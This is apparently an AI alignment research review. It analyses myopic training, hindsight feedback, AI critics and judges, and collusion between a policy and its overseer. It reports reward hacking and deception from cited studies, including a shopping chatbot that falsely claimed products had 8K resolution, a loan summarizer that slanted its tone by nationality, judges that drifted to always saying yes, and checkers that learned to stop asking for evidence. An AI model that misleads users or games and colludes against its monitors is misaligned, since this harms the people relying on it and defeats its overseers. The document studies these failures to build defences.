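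In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing among three products. The chatbot can see the full table of features, while the shopper has to ask about them. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without a required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

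During training, all the ratings came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from humans. It played the shopper, chose whether to buy, and compared pairs of conversations with the chatbot. Under immediate feedback, it made the comparison without information about how the purchase turned out. Under hindsight feedback, it first received a simulated result, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirement. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons and used 10,000 of them to train smaller chatbots.

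Immediate feedback raised the simulated shopper's satisfaction while driving its real score below zero. In one conversation, the resulting chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight answered truthfully. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot in ten shopping scenarios, with these average results:

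| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopper's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The improvement from hindsight training also extended to other subjects. The average score on a general hallucination benchmark was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.50 after hindsight training, and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

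This is a problem for anyone who relies on myopic training and an unaided rater. Lindner told Filan that ordinary training on human feedback is already a kind of MONA, because it typically optimizes one response at a time. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had a short-sighted objective and an evaluator who judged responses by predicting their consequences, and it still learned to mislead.

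Liang and colleagues also explain why the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. After a conversation, a shopper's expectations depend partly on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can gain by distorting them. A simulator can work out what a product is like without reading the conversation. It may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them and so has no incentive to try.

However, the same safeguard would not stop the hack in the loan task. Suppose a simulator predicts the loan decision from the policy's summary, and the designers then tell the rater whether that decision matches the label in records that the summary can't affect. The slanted summary still leads to more decisions that match the labels, so it still gets the better rating. Hindsight protects the shopper against exaggerated promises because it shows whether they got what they wanted, a suitable product at a good price.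 In the loan task, it shows whether the decision matches a biased label, which isn't what the designers want.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that the hindsight method addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, while their concern is the multi-step hacks that hindsight can cause. They cite their loan experiment with the frozen model as an example. For future superhuman models, they think it safer to keep approval based on foresight and to handle single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight. The loan experiment supports their concern about multi-step hacks, but their recommendation has less support because they did not test it against the misleading chatbot. Liang and colleagues studied short consultations and acknowledge that complex processes with many stages would need more adaptive simulation.

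Filan imagined an AI that makes mildly toxic chemicals, which leave the rater woozy and inclined to approve of everything. Lindner suggested that simulation might make raters more careful, because a rater who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving would probably become suspicious. If they gave their rating only after taking it, they might no longer be able to object. Filan replied that a suspicious rater might also reject an unusual business plan that the simulator correctly predicts will do well.

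Seeing the path also helps the rater only if it shows the bad part. It does in the chemical example, but a simulation of the loan task would show a cautious summary followed by a correct rejection. The rater would have little reason to object unless they also saw what happened to an identical applicant of the other nationality.

### Learned approval in the gridworld

In Heath's Camera Dropbox experiment (March 2026), the best policy trained with learned approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That is hardly better than the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which behaved as intended 7.7% of the time and hacked 91.5% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that learned predictions are safe. Heath took the figures for exact approval and ordinary training from data that MONA's developers had released, rather than retraining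 those policies.

The absence of hacking is weak evidence because the policy had barely learned to do anything. An episode in this gridworld can last 50 steps, so a training run of 1,536 steps may contain only about 31 full-length episodes. The policies in the released data had roughly 650 times as much training. A policy that rarely completes the intended task is unlikely to complete the longer sequence of moves the hack requires. Heath makes the same point and says longer training could lead to competence or to hacking.

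He also describes two explanations that his results can't separate. The approval may have steered the policy away from hacking, or it may have been too weak to teach the policy anything coherent. The approval came from simple logistic classifiers, and most settings had only one training run.

A more informative experiment would train the learned-approval policy for about a million steps and use a forecaster that predicts only the measured score, without Heath's separate prediction of hacking. It could also start from a policy that already blocks the camera. In the MONA paper, training with exact approval removed this behavior from such a policy. If learned approval also removed it, lack of skill could not explain its absence.

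Farquhar and colleagues tested a different kind of imperfect approval in the same gridworld by adding random noise to the exact values. The myopic policy behaved as intended less consistently as the noise increased. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without hacking. This is encouraging if a rater's assistant makes random mistakes, but much less so if it accurately forecasts the wrong thing, because those forecasts consistently favour whatever raises the score.

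Filan proposed an experiment to find out how much a limited predictor would reduce performance. Researchers would train a Go program myopically, basing approval on the position judgments of a second program about as good as a strong amateur, and see how far the new program could surpass the second one. Lindner liked the idea. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, the experiment would measure the loss of ability but couldn't show whether hacks get through.

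### Forecasts compared with criticisms

An assistant can criticize the step the rater is judging instead of giving a forecast, which nobody can check against the result until the task is over. The rater can check a good criticism before giving approval.

The two kinds of advice can differ greatly, as the teacher in the loan task shows. Her income exceeded her expenses by $355, yet the summary for the Welsh version of her application described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. A critic could point out that her expenses take up 99% of her income. The rater can confirm this by dividing her expenses by her income, and then lower the summary's grade. A forecaster would rate the same summary highly, because its upbeat tone makes acceptance more likely and "accept" is the label for every Welsh applicant.

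The experiments with human raters by Saunders and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues also somewhat support using advice that people can check. Neither group tested forecasts of how a long task would turn out, so this evidence is indirect.

Criticisms provide less foresight than forecasts. A rater who receives only criticisms may reject an odd step whose value would appear ten steps later, when a forecast could have persuaded the rater to accept it. One compromise is for the rater to investigate a surprisingly high forecast but give the step no extra credit until someone has explained the forecast in terms the rater can check.

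Even a truthful and checkable criticism can miss a slant made up of true statements. The policy made a good application look doubtful by stressing that it contained no credit history. This was accurate, so a rater who read only that application would find nothing to correct. The useful criticism is that none of the other applications contained a credit history either, and the rater needs to see some of them to check it.

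## Is a separately trained assistant safe if it was rewarded for results?

Separate training alone does not make an assistant safe if it was rewarded for results. When developers train the assistant in its own run, training the policy doesn't change the assistant's weights, and the two models have no shared reward to increase together. But when the assistant starts advising raters, it still has the behaviors its own training rewarded, including any that raised its final score in ways nobody understands.

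Suppose developers train a critic for the loan task on old applications and reward it whenever the final decision matches the label. The critic can truthfully point out that the teacher's expenses take up 99% of her income, and a rater can check this. Raising the point leads to a gloomier summary and a rejection, which matches the label for an English applicant but not for a Welsh applicant with the same finances. Training therefore teaches the critic to raise it only for English applicants. A rater who checks the arithmetic will find it correct every time, but will mark down cheerful summaries only when the applicant is English. A myopic policy trained on those ratings will learn to slant its summaries, even though it never shared an update with the critic.

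### What the assistant's training rewards

How much long-term pressure an assistant can carry depends mostly on what its developers rewarded. These are the main options:

| Training signal | How far ahead it looks | What could reach the rater's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of a criticism | Only until a person reads it | The person's tastes and blind spots, but no later results unless the person had seen them |
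| Known errors, such as a planted bug | Not at all, because the error is already in the work | Gaps in the list of errors, and later results if people found the errors by tracing failures backwards |
| Whether the policy's revised answer is correct | One revision | Any advice that gets the revision past the checker, including advice that exploits a faulty checker |
| Final task score | To the end of the task | Any feature of a step that tends to raise the score, including the first move of a multi-step reward hack |
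| A user's later satisfaction | Past the end of the task, perhaps by weeks | Anything that later pleases the user, including changes to what the user expects or notices |

Short-range signals can go wrong too, but usually in ways that people can see. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic whose reward depended on how many human-written criticisms it reproduced, so it learned to write far too many. A stricter measure of similarity worked for longer, but late in training the critic began to repeat identical criticisms, and its reward for matching people rose while a separate outcome reward fell. A rater would soon notice this kind of repetition in an assistant. Such an assistant also has no particular tendency to favour steps whose benefits come later.

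Long-range signals are attractive because they are often closer to what people want. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers' satisfaction distinguished the honest chatbot from the misleading one only after they learned what they had bought. But an assistant trained on such a signal applies what it learned to every step it advises on, including early steps that myopic training was supposed to protect from the influence of later rewards.

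### Critics rewarded for a successful revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a critic for computer programs that was trained on the middle signal in the table. The critic reads a programming problem and a first attempt, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model, the generator, revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic started as a copy of the generator, an open model called Qwen2.5-Coder, and the generator's weights stayed fixed throughout training.

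Xie and colleagues first fine-tuned the critic on criticisms that a model had written with access to test results. They then trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the critic writes several criticisms of the same program and those that do better than the group's average are reinforced. The training set contained 18,820 problems.

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the generator solved 7.88% of them unaided and 8.36% with criticism from an untrained copy of itself. With the trained critic's help, it solved 11.76% after one revision and 16.24% after five. That first revision fixed incorrect programs for 4.73% of the problems and broke correct ones for 0.85%.

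The critic also helped a stronger model that it had never trained with. Five rounds of its criticism raised GPT-4o's success rate on the same problems from 20.61% to 25.45%. Separate training therefore offers limited protection, because advice that the critic learned from one model's results also changed another model's results.

A critic trained on outcomes can also change the work in ways its reward doesn't measure, without hacking its reward. On a different set of problems, the trained critic raised the generator's success rate from 30.54% to 33.21%, but the share of programs that ran out of time also rose, from 10.54% to 16.61%. Xie and colleagues think the revised programs were more thorough and therefore slower. The critic received no reward for either a timeout or a wrong answer, so its training didn't favor one failure over the other.

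A more serious problem for raters is that a critic can be good at prompting revisions but bad at judging the original work. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in mathematics critics trained only on the results of revision. Critics rewarded for a correct revised answer became too cautious and seldom got wrong answers changed. When the reward was highest for turning a wrong answer into a right one, critics became too aggressive and spoiled more correct answers. Under each reward, critics got better at recognizing one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognizing the other.

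*ReCrit* (2026), which trains the model that responds to criticism, points out a likely reason. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model corrected an error after criticism or was right all along. It is also the same whether the model was always wrong or abandoned a correct answer under criticism.

Xi and colleagues solved much of the problem by training in two stages. In the first, the critic earns reward only when its verdict on the original answer is right. In the second, it earns

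$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict on the original was correct. A further penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. They compared this with their own run of the CTRL method, using a model with 7 billion parameters on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model solved 45.74% without a critic, 53.86% with the CTRL critic and 58.40% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic judged 71.42% of original answers correctly, and the two-stage critic 85.20%.

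A rater should care more about the second pair of numbers, because the rater is judging the step as it stands. But to give the first-stage reward, someone has to know whether the original was right. Mathematics problems come with answers, but loan summaries and research plans usually don't, so for those tasks developers may be tempted to reward the critic only for the final result.

Designers can sometimes block a shortcut that they have thought of. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a helper that rewrites questions before another model answers them, and earns reward when the answer is correct. An easy way to succeed would be to put the answer into the question. The helper's reward is therefore

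$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and $R_{\text{leak}}$ is 1 if a separate model finds the right answer much easier to predict from the rewritten question than from the original. The designers of the loan task could adapt this test by measuring how much easier it becomes to guess an applicant's nationality after the policy follows a criticism. They could do so only because they already know that nationality is the thing to look for.

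None of these critics advised a human rater or helped to train a myopic policy. Their rewards also depended only on the next revision, which was usually scored by a fairly reliable check. The experiments show that rewarding results changes an assistant's advice and that the advice works on unfamiliar models, but they don't show such an assistant teaching anyone a multi-step reward hack.

### Step scores computed from results

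An assistant can also learn from scores for individual steps, which may look like a safer, more local kind of training. It matters where the scores come from. To score a partial solution without paying people, developers often have a model complete it many times and count the successes. With $N$ completions, the estimated quality of step $t$ is

$$\hat q_t = \frac{\text{number of completions that end correctly}}{N}$$

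If six out of eight completions reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. The score is assigned to a single step, but it depends entirely on how the task ends.

The English version of the teacher's application is labeled "reject". Suppose a model makes eight loan decisions from a plain summary and rejects her only twice, because her income exceeds her expenses. From a gloomy summary, it rejects her seven times. The plain summary scores 0.25 and the gloomy one 0.875. These numbers are invented, but the method would produce the same pattern whenever tone influences the decision. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to recommend a gloomy tone for this applicant, one step at a time.

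According to Farquhar and colleagues, MONA's ban on approval based on observed results rules out several automatic methods for scoring steps. One example they cite is Math-Shepherd, a 2024 system for mathematical reasoning that scores a step using completions sampled from that point. These completions are observed consequences of the policy's step, even if its own attempt has not finished when the score is computed. Using them as approval recreates the conditions in which Farquhar and colleagues' policy learned to signal nationality to a frozen decision-maker through the tone of its summaries.

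The rule is less clear about an assistant that learned from such scores earlier and now advises without sampling anything. It observes no consequences of the current step, so it arguably complies. But elsewhere in the paper, Farquhar and colleagues advise against constructing step rewards from outcome information at all, which would exclude this assistant too. The broader advice fits MONA's purpose better, because the assistant's weights now hold an average of past results, and the rater can't tell which features of a step the assistant learned to favour from them.

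Step scores that avoid outcomes can also be exploited. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a scoring model on an AI's verification of solutions, without known correct answers, then used it to train policies. Some policies appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the scoring model gave full marks for that problem instead. When the reward included the share of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many tiny ones. Under another reward formula, they put the whole solution into a single step. A developer who reads a few solutions can spot these tricks and add rules against them, as MONA's developers hope will be possible for single-step reward hacks. It is much harder to spot a preference for gloom that shows up only as a higher score for some applicants.

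### When the assistant can gain by steering

The assistant in these examples only repeats advice that worked in the past. If its developers kept rewarding it for results while the policy trained, it could also gain by influencing what the rater approves. Those approvals shape the policy that produces later steps, so the assistant could gain even if its advice made the current result worse.

Suppose a piece of steering costs the assistant $c$ on the current rating and raises its reward by $g$ on each of the next $n$ ratings. It pays when

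$$ng > c$$

If steering loses the assistant 0.1 reward now and gains it 0.002 on each later rating affected, steering raises its total reward once it affects more than 50 later ratings. If the reward for each piece of advice stops at the current rating, the number of later ratings that count, $n$, is zero, and steering never raises total reward. The assistant's horizon therefore matters even when the policy's horizon is a single step.

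Several other things must also be true. The rater must follow the advice often enough to change what the policy learns, and the policy must change soon enough to affect results that the assistant is rewarded for. The policy that earns the assistant the most reward must differ from the one the rater wants; otherwise, the assistant is only giving good advice. The rater must fail to notice the steering, and the assistant must be able to find this strategy, either by trial and error or by understanding how its advice affects the policy's training.

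An assistant would be slow to learn steering by trial and error. If a run has 1,000 independent loan decisions, each worth +1 or −1, and 70% match the label, the total varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about 29. With the numbers above, a single piece of steering at the start adds about 1.9 to the total. Developers would need roughly 470 runs with the steering and 470 without it before the expected difference between the two averages was as large as its standard error. A consistent tilt in all the advice would be easier to learn, because its effects would add up. A capable assistant that already understood how policies are trained might need little trial and error.

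The critics built by Xie and colleagues and Xi and colleagues don't meet these conditions. In both experiments, the model receiving criticism had fixed weights, so the criticism couldn't shape its later behavior, and the critic's reward depended on only one revision. The experiments are therefore not evidence for or against strategic steering. A test would have to let the advice change a policy, reward the assistant for what that policy did much later, and check whether the assistant's advice differed from that of an assistant rewarded one rating at a time.

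### A judge can pass on more than its opinion

Experiments support one part of this story, that a judge's scores can change a model in ways that nobody reading the work would notice. They are about subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 in student models trained on number sequences that a biased teacher model had written.

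In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had the student write the numbers itself. A judge told to love a certain animal, such as cats, then chose the best and worst of each set of five sequences. Training on those choices made the student more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, and reversing the choices made it less likely. The effect was weaker for pandas. In some cases, a second round of writing, judging and training strengthened the effect. The student and judge were separate copies of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

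These choices exaggerated the bias because the researchers compared each sequence's score from the biased judge with its score from a neutral one. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed this exaggeration by training students with GRPO on the full score from a single judge. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the score was the likelihood the judge assigned to each list. The judge was usually the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal. To isolate the effect of that preference, Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal.

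After 80 training steps, the student's preference had moved towards its judge's in 17 of the 46 testable combinations of model, animals and text. In two of the combinations, the effect disappeared when training used only the part of the reward that both judges shared. Even with the full reward, the effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. The method also worked for some less innocent traits. A judge that favoured harsh answers made one student describe itself as harsher, although the student had written only meaningless syllables.

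This setup was myopic, since each list earned one immediate score and no later reward. So a short-sighted policy can pick up something from its judge that doesn't appear in the task. But the judge had no stake in the result, and a preference for elephants isn't a long-term incentive. A long-term incentive would leak only if the hidden preference were for features that raise a later score. Neither study tested that, and neither put a person between the judge and the student. A human rater might make the signal noisier. But Kim and Choi found in two settings that ranks worked about as well as exact scores, so a rater who adopted an assistant's ranking might pass the preference on.

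### How independent are separately trained models?

Kim and Choi's results depended heavily on the judge and student having a common origin. When the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model, they could not establish transfer in any single combination. The judge still had its preference, but it favoured different lists, which didn't push the student the same way. For this channel, choosing an unrelated assistant probably helps much more than training a related one separately.

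A judge can also misjudge ordinary quality when it shares an origin with the model it is judging. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. They measured how far each judge raised its own student's win rate above the average from two judges. "Leakage" in the title refers to this bias towards students of a related model, which involves no later outcome. The bias was between 16% and 28% for every pairing that included Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. A shared source of training text is therefore a warning sign, though it doesn't always produce a measurable bias. If a policy had learned from an assistant's text, the assistant might praise the policy's style to the rater just because it is familiar.

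Models with no obvious connection also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model that marked other models' answers tended to overrate weaker models, because it accepted the errors they shared with it.

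*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same favouritism in judges of free-text answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge still tended to get higher scores after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

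Adding more assistants helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.5 for a real set of ten, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compared two judges trained with the same reinforcement learning but different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A second run of the same training therefore gives a rater even less independent evidence than a different model does.

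Similarity between the assistant and the model it checks may also help. Saunders and colleagues used the same model as writer and critic, so they expected the critic to know about any mistake that the writer knew about. An unrelated critic might lack that knowledge. Still, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a checker of the same size from a different family worked as well as a much stronger one on a broad test of knowledge, though the stronger checker did better on open-ended factual questions. An assistant from a different family is probably a good default if it knows enough about the task.

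These studies measure shared blind spots, not incentives, but they are relevant because a second assistant may miss an exploit for the same reason as the first. Even two assistants with nothing in common can learn to give the same bad advice if their developers reward them for the same score. If a Llama critic and a Gemini critic were both trained on the biased loan labels, both would have an incentive to recommend gloomy summaries for English applicants, and a rater who consulted both would probably find their agreement reassuring.

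## Do policy and assistant collude when they are trained together?

The policy and assistant can collude if behavior that weakens the check raises both models' rewards. If lenient advice earns reward for the assistant and careless work then earns approval for the policy, training reinforces both behaviors, even without secret messages or any intent to cheat. But the rewards seem to matter more than joint training. Collusion has appeared between models that weren't being trained, and one joint training run almost eliminated it.

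Collusion brings back a long-term incentive only when one of the rewards depends on how the task turns out. If a policy writes empty summaries and an assistant praises them, the check has failed, but no later reward has influenced anything. On the loan task, by contrast, developers might reward the policy for the rater's approval and the assistant for decisions that match the label. Some of the policy's summaries will slant a little by chance, and those will lead to more matching decisions. The assistant learns to praise them, the rater approves more of them, and the policy writes more, so both rewards rise. An assistant trained alongside the policy can learn to praise new kinds of slant as the policy happens to produce them, while one trained only on old applications would mostly praise the kinds in its records.

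### Three ways to reward two models

Developers can set up the rewards in three basic ways:

| Arrangement | How the rewards work | When defeating the check pays both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Policy and assistant receive the same score | Whenever a weaker check raises that score |
| Opposed rewards | The assistant gains what the policy loses | Never, if the rewards are fully opposed |
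| Separate rewards in shared weights | One model earns one score for its work and another for its verdicts, and training tries to raise the sum | When worse work adds more to the second score than it takes from the first |

On the loan task, a shared reward could mean that the assistant earns whatever approval the rater gives the policy. The assistant would then gain by praising any summary, good or bad. With opposed rewards, it would gain from every criticism that lowered the rater's approval. Fully opposed rewards rule out collusion because two rewards that always add up to the same total cannot both rise. But real designs usually include other reward terms, and the models can have a common interest in those.

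### When the verdict is also the reward

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme form of shared reward, in which a single model was both policy and judge. The model, Cohere's Command R7B, answered prompts containing several instructions, such as a length limit or a word to avoid. It then marked on a checklist whether its answer had followed each instruction. Its reward depended on how many items it marked "yes".

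The model could earn more reward by following instructions better or by saying yes more readily, and nothing in the training favored the former. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can score, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

A separate verifier with fixed weights removes the second option, because updates to the policy can't make the verifier more lenient. With a larger model as the verifier, the policy's score rose to 85.0%. With a fixed copy of the untrained policy as the verifier, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. That run was shorter than the one that collapsed, but it suggests that a weak verifier alone only keeps the policy from improving, and that the collapse happens when the verifier changes along with the policy.

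Dash and colleagues also found ways to avoid the collapse while keeping the shared weights. They trained the model's verdicts partly on examples with known answers, took several verdicts on each checklist item, and penalized "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed the overall check. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Too strong a penalty reduced the benefit, probably because it also discouraged correct "yes" verdicts.

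A policy can also learn to get wrong answers accepted by a judge that hasn't become more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts to choose which answers to reinforce. In the main experiment, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed wrong answers from before and after training to the original judge, with its weights frozen. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so training had made the policy's mistakes more convincing. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the later wrong answers. A Llama model's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%.

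Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When the model reasoned normally and solved most problems, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller. This limits the finding, but raters are most likely to want an assistant for tasks on which the policy often fails.

The remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before using the policy's. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its instructions only told it to recompute the result, and 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. Using verdicts from the judge that answered first as the training reward kept false acceptances at zero. An assistant on the loan task could list the relevant facts from an application before reading the policy's summary, then show the rater where its list and the summary differ. This protects the rater only if the assistant can identify those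 facts well itself and doesn't share the policy's mistakes.

### Rewarding the assistant for finding faults

In *Code-A1* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues trained one model to write programs and another to write tests for them. Both started from the same checkpoint. The programmer earned more when its code passed the tests, and the tester earned more when the code failed them. If $P$ is the share of new tests that the code passes, the opposed parts of the rewards are

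$$R_{\text{programmer}} = P \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = 1-P$$

They always add up to 1, so the programmer can gain only what the tester loses.

The tester also earned reward for valid tests, meaning tests that ran properly and predicted the right result. Wang and colleagues gave validity half the weight, but in another run they gave it all the weight, so the tester no longer earned anything for exposing faults. It settled on trivial tests, which inflated the programmer's rewards. Both models then earned high rewards, although the tests no longer worked as a check. The models shared no parameters and neither earned anything for helping the other, but this didn't prevent collusion once their rewards were no longer opposed.

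Rewarding the tester only for making code fail, the opposite extreme, didn't work either. Training became unstable and the tests were worse. The tester scored 3.94 on a measure that combines the tests' accuracy with their ability to catch bugs, compared with 7.14 when the two goals had equal weight.

The full design also keeps a collection of tests that the programmer failed earlier. With $h$ as the pass rate on those old tests, the two rewards become

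$$R_{\text{programmer}} = \frac{h+P}{2} \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \frac{h-P+1}{2}$$

again leaving out the tester's reward for validity. Their sum is $h + \tfrac{1}{2}$, so both models gain when the programmer fixes old bugs. That is a common interest the designers want them to have.

Wang and colleagues argue that a single model in both roles would collude with itself if it could see its code while writing tests, because it would write tests the code was sure to pass. They didn't demonstrate this, since the single model in their comparison wrote its tests without seeing the code. At the smallest model size, its programs scored only slightly worse on average than those of a programmer trained with a separate tester (55.9% against 57.0%). Seeing the code does help a separate tester, as hiding it lowered the programmer's score on one benchmark from 72.7% to 68.7%. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and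 Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which does use one model for both jobs, warns that rewarding a test just because correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests.

This design is hard to use for raters because it relies on having a correct program for every problem. Wang and colleagues ran each proposed test on that program, corrected wrong predictions and threw out tests that didn't run. A rater judging a research plan has no such reference. An assistant rewarded for lowering the rater's approval could invent faults, and the rater would have to recognize that they were invented. Debate also depends on the judge's ability to recognize invented faults.

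### One model with two rewards

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single model to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. Training maximizes the sum of two objectives, with equal weight in their experiments:

$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + J_{\text{verify}}$$

A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. When judging, the model scores each of two programs, and the scores are converted to values between 0 and 1. A score earns reward only if its converted value is within 0.2 of the correct value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one.

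The danger is what Singh and colleagues call the "empty solution loop". An empty program is obviously wrong, so a model that writes two of them can score both near zero and earn almost the full reward for judging. As an invented example, consider a hard set of problems on which the model's honest attempts earn 0.3 on average for solving and 0.6 for judging, or 0.9 in total. If it writes only empty programs, it earns nothing for solving and 1.0 for judging. The worthless programs now earn more in total. In general, this happens when

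$$1-v > s$$

where $s$ is the average reward for solving and $v$ is the average reward for judging honest attempts. It is most likely on problems that are hard both to solve and to judge, which unfortunately are also the ones on which a rater most needs help.

This arithmetic shows why the collapsed behavior would be rewarded, but not how training would produce it. Singh and colleagues reward each program for its own correctness and each verdict for its own accuracy, so a correct verdict doesn't directly reinforce the empty program it judged. Any drift toward collapse would have to come from side effects of updating the shared weights. Singh and colleagues write that the solver "may collapse" in this way, but don't say how often it did. The incentive would be much more direct if developers rewarded the policy for the assistant's accuracy, since the policy would then earn reward for being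 easy to judge.

To prevent the loop, Singh and colleagues train the model to judge only pairs that contain at least one correct program. If every program is empty, there are no pairs to judge and the model gets no reward. As in Code-A1, this works only where someone can tell which programs are correct. The 0.2 threshold addresses another failure, in which the judge gives every program a safe, middling score. In a version that judged programs one at a time, leaving out the threshold also made the model worse at writing them, so a badly designed reward for judging can harm the writing when both depend on the same weights.

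With these protections, joint training worked better than ordinary training on program writing alone, given the same model and the same total number of attempts per problem. The share of problems solved on the first try was 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. The jointly trained model made half as many attempts at writing programs, because the rest of its attempts went into judging.

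Singh and colleagues also trained the model to judge programs that its original version had written before training began. The resulting model did worse on all three benchmarks when it had to choose among its own programs, probably because they were unlike the programs it had trained on. An assistant may have the same problem if its training examples come from an older version of the policy. But this experiment doesn't directly test a frozen assistant, because it fixed only the judge's training programs, while the judge's weights kept changing in both versions.

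### Collusion without messages or plans

Economists have studied a simple form of collusion in pricing software. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of simulated sellers. Each seller saw only the two prices from the previous round, exchanged no messages, and learned from its own profit. It stored what it learned in a table of numbers that could not hold a deliberate plan. Prices still ended up about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

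Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the trained sellers and found little support for the well-known explanation that such sellers learn to punish each other for cutting prices. A seller reacted to a rival's price increase in much the same way as to a price cut. The best possible change of strategy would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average, so prices stayed high because the sellers had never found the better strategy, not because the threat of punishment deterred them. When the sellers met frozen sellers from other training runs, the excess in prices fell by 80%, so the high prices depended on two sellers having learned together.

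These sellers valued future profits, so they were not myopic. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite earlier work by Hansen and colleagues in which simpler learners that could not punish a rival also reached high prices. This is some reason to doubt that making both policy and assistant short-sighted would be enough to prevent collusion. The comparison is loose, because no seller was checking another's work.

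Developers could test for collusion by replacing the assistant with one from another training run and checking whether the ratings of the policy's work fall. If they do, and an independent check supports the lower ratings, joint training had probably led the original assistant to approve bad work from the policy. The test would miss a habit that both assistants had learned from the same faulty reward.

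### Checkers that stop checking

Language models can start colluding without any training. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed this in a game that Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and extend in *PROVE*. Two copies of a model play ten rounds. In each round, each copy does a task, such as finding a bug in a program, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of how the other copy did the task. But logs usually run to thousands of characters and the copies can send only about a thousand, so the complete log never arrives and the rule always requires rejection.

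The agents' score follows a different principle. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the work was actually correct, and both agents receive the points from both verdicts. If the work is correct with probability $p$, an agent that hasn't seen the log can expect

$$\text{accept: } 10p \qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p)$$

In this game, the other agent is right about 87% of the time, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule will usually learn afterwards that its verdict was wrong, so accurate feedback trains it to stop asking for evidence.

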